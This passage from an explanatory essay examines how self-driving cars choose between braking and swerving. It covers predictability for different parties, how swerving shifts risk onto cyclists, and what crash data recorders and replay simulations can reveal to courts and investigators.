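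This is a valid argument for predictability, but it has little to do with switching boundaries, because the driver behind can't see whether the car is 3 mm to the left or right of one. It helps that driver if the car does what people expect in that kind of situation, begins its manoeuvre early and sticks to its choice. A deterministic policy doesn't guarantee this, since it can repeat its manoeuvre exactly from the same state and still surprise other drivers.

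A swerve can also move the risk to a third party. Suppose braking leaves a 10% chance of hitting a parked van. Swerving reduces this to 1% but adds a 3% chance of hitting a cyclist in the next lane. The total chance of a collision falls from 10% to 4%, but the cyclist, who was in no danger before, now faces most of that risk. Regulation 157 addresses this case by not requiring the car to avoid a collision if doing so would cause another.

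The UK's two law commissions consulted on a safety standard for automated vehicles, and the report published by the Scottish Law Commission discusses how fairly risk is distributed as well as how safe the vehicles should be on average. A learned policy could distribute risk unfairly without anyone intending it. If its simulator contained few cyclists on the left, it may have learned to swerve left too readily, and every car running the same network would then put cyclists on that side at extra risk.

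### Who needs to predict what

| Who | What they need to know | Is exact repeatability enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which manoeuvre the car uses from each state | No, the engineer also has to find the boundaries |
| Regulator | That every manoeuvre the car may use is safe enough | No, a car can repeat an unsafe manoeuvre |
| Passenger | What the car is about to do, especially if they may have to take over | No, the passenger can't see the policy's inputs |
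| Other driver | What the car will probably do next, judging by what is visible | No, two starts that look the same may lead to different manoeuvres |
| Court | Why the car did what it did, and whether it should have | It helps investigators to reconstruct the event |

An unexpected swerve mainly alarms a passenger who has no controls, but it is more serious in a car whose user must be ready to take over. A user who expects braking may grab the wheel when the car starts to swerve, and the car may then complete neither manoeuvre.

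Courts and investigators can examine the event only afterwards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2021) illustrates their difficulty with a girl called Molly, who is crossing a road alone when an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits her and nobody else sees it. The ITU surveyed people about what they expect of automated vehicles after such a collision, including what data the vehicles should record.

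GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a May 2026 proposal to amend the draft GTR. The proposal specifies visual images from 7 s before an event to 7 s after it. At 20 m/s, a car travels 140 m in the 7 s before the event, so the images would include the whole approach to the blocked lane. They could show whether the left side was free when the car swerved left.

The recorded data may not be enough to reproduce the decision. If the recorder stores the car's position to the nearest 5 cm and the switching boundary lies within that margin, the car in a simulation based on the record may swerve the other way. Investigators would need the exact inputs to the network, the software version and, for a random policy, the random numbers it drew. A manufacturer could record all of these, but Sidley and the Alliance don't mention random numbers or network inputs in their descriptions of the UN rules.

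Even a perfect replay only shows what caused the manoeuvre. "The car was 3 mm to the left of the boundary" may correctly explain why it swerved left, but it doesn't justify the swerve if a cyclist was there. To judge whether the swerve was justified, the court needs to know what the alternatives would have led to. Investigators can find this out by rerunning the encounter and forcing the car to make each of the other manoeuvres. If one of them avoids the collision, the manufacturer has to explain why its policy didn't select it.
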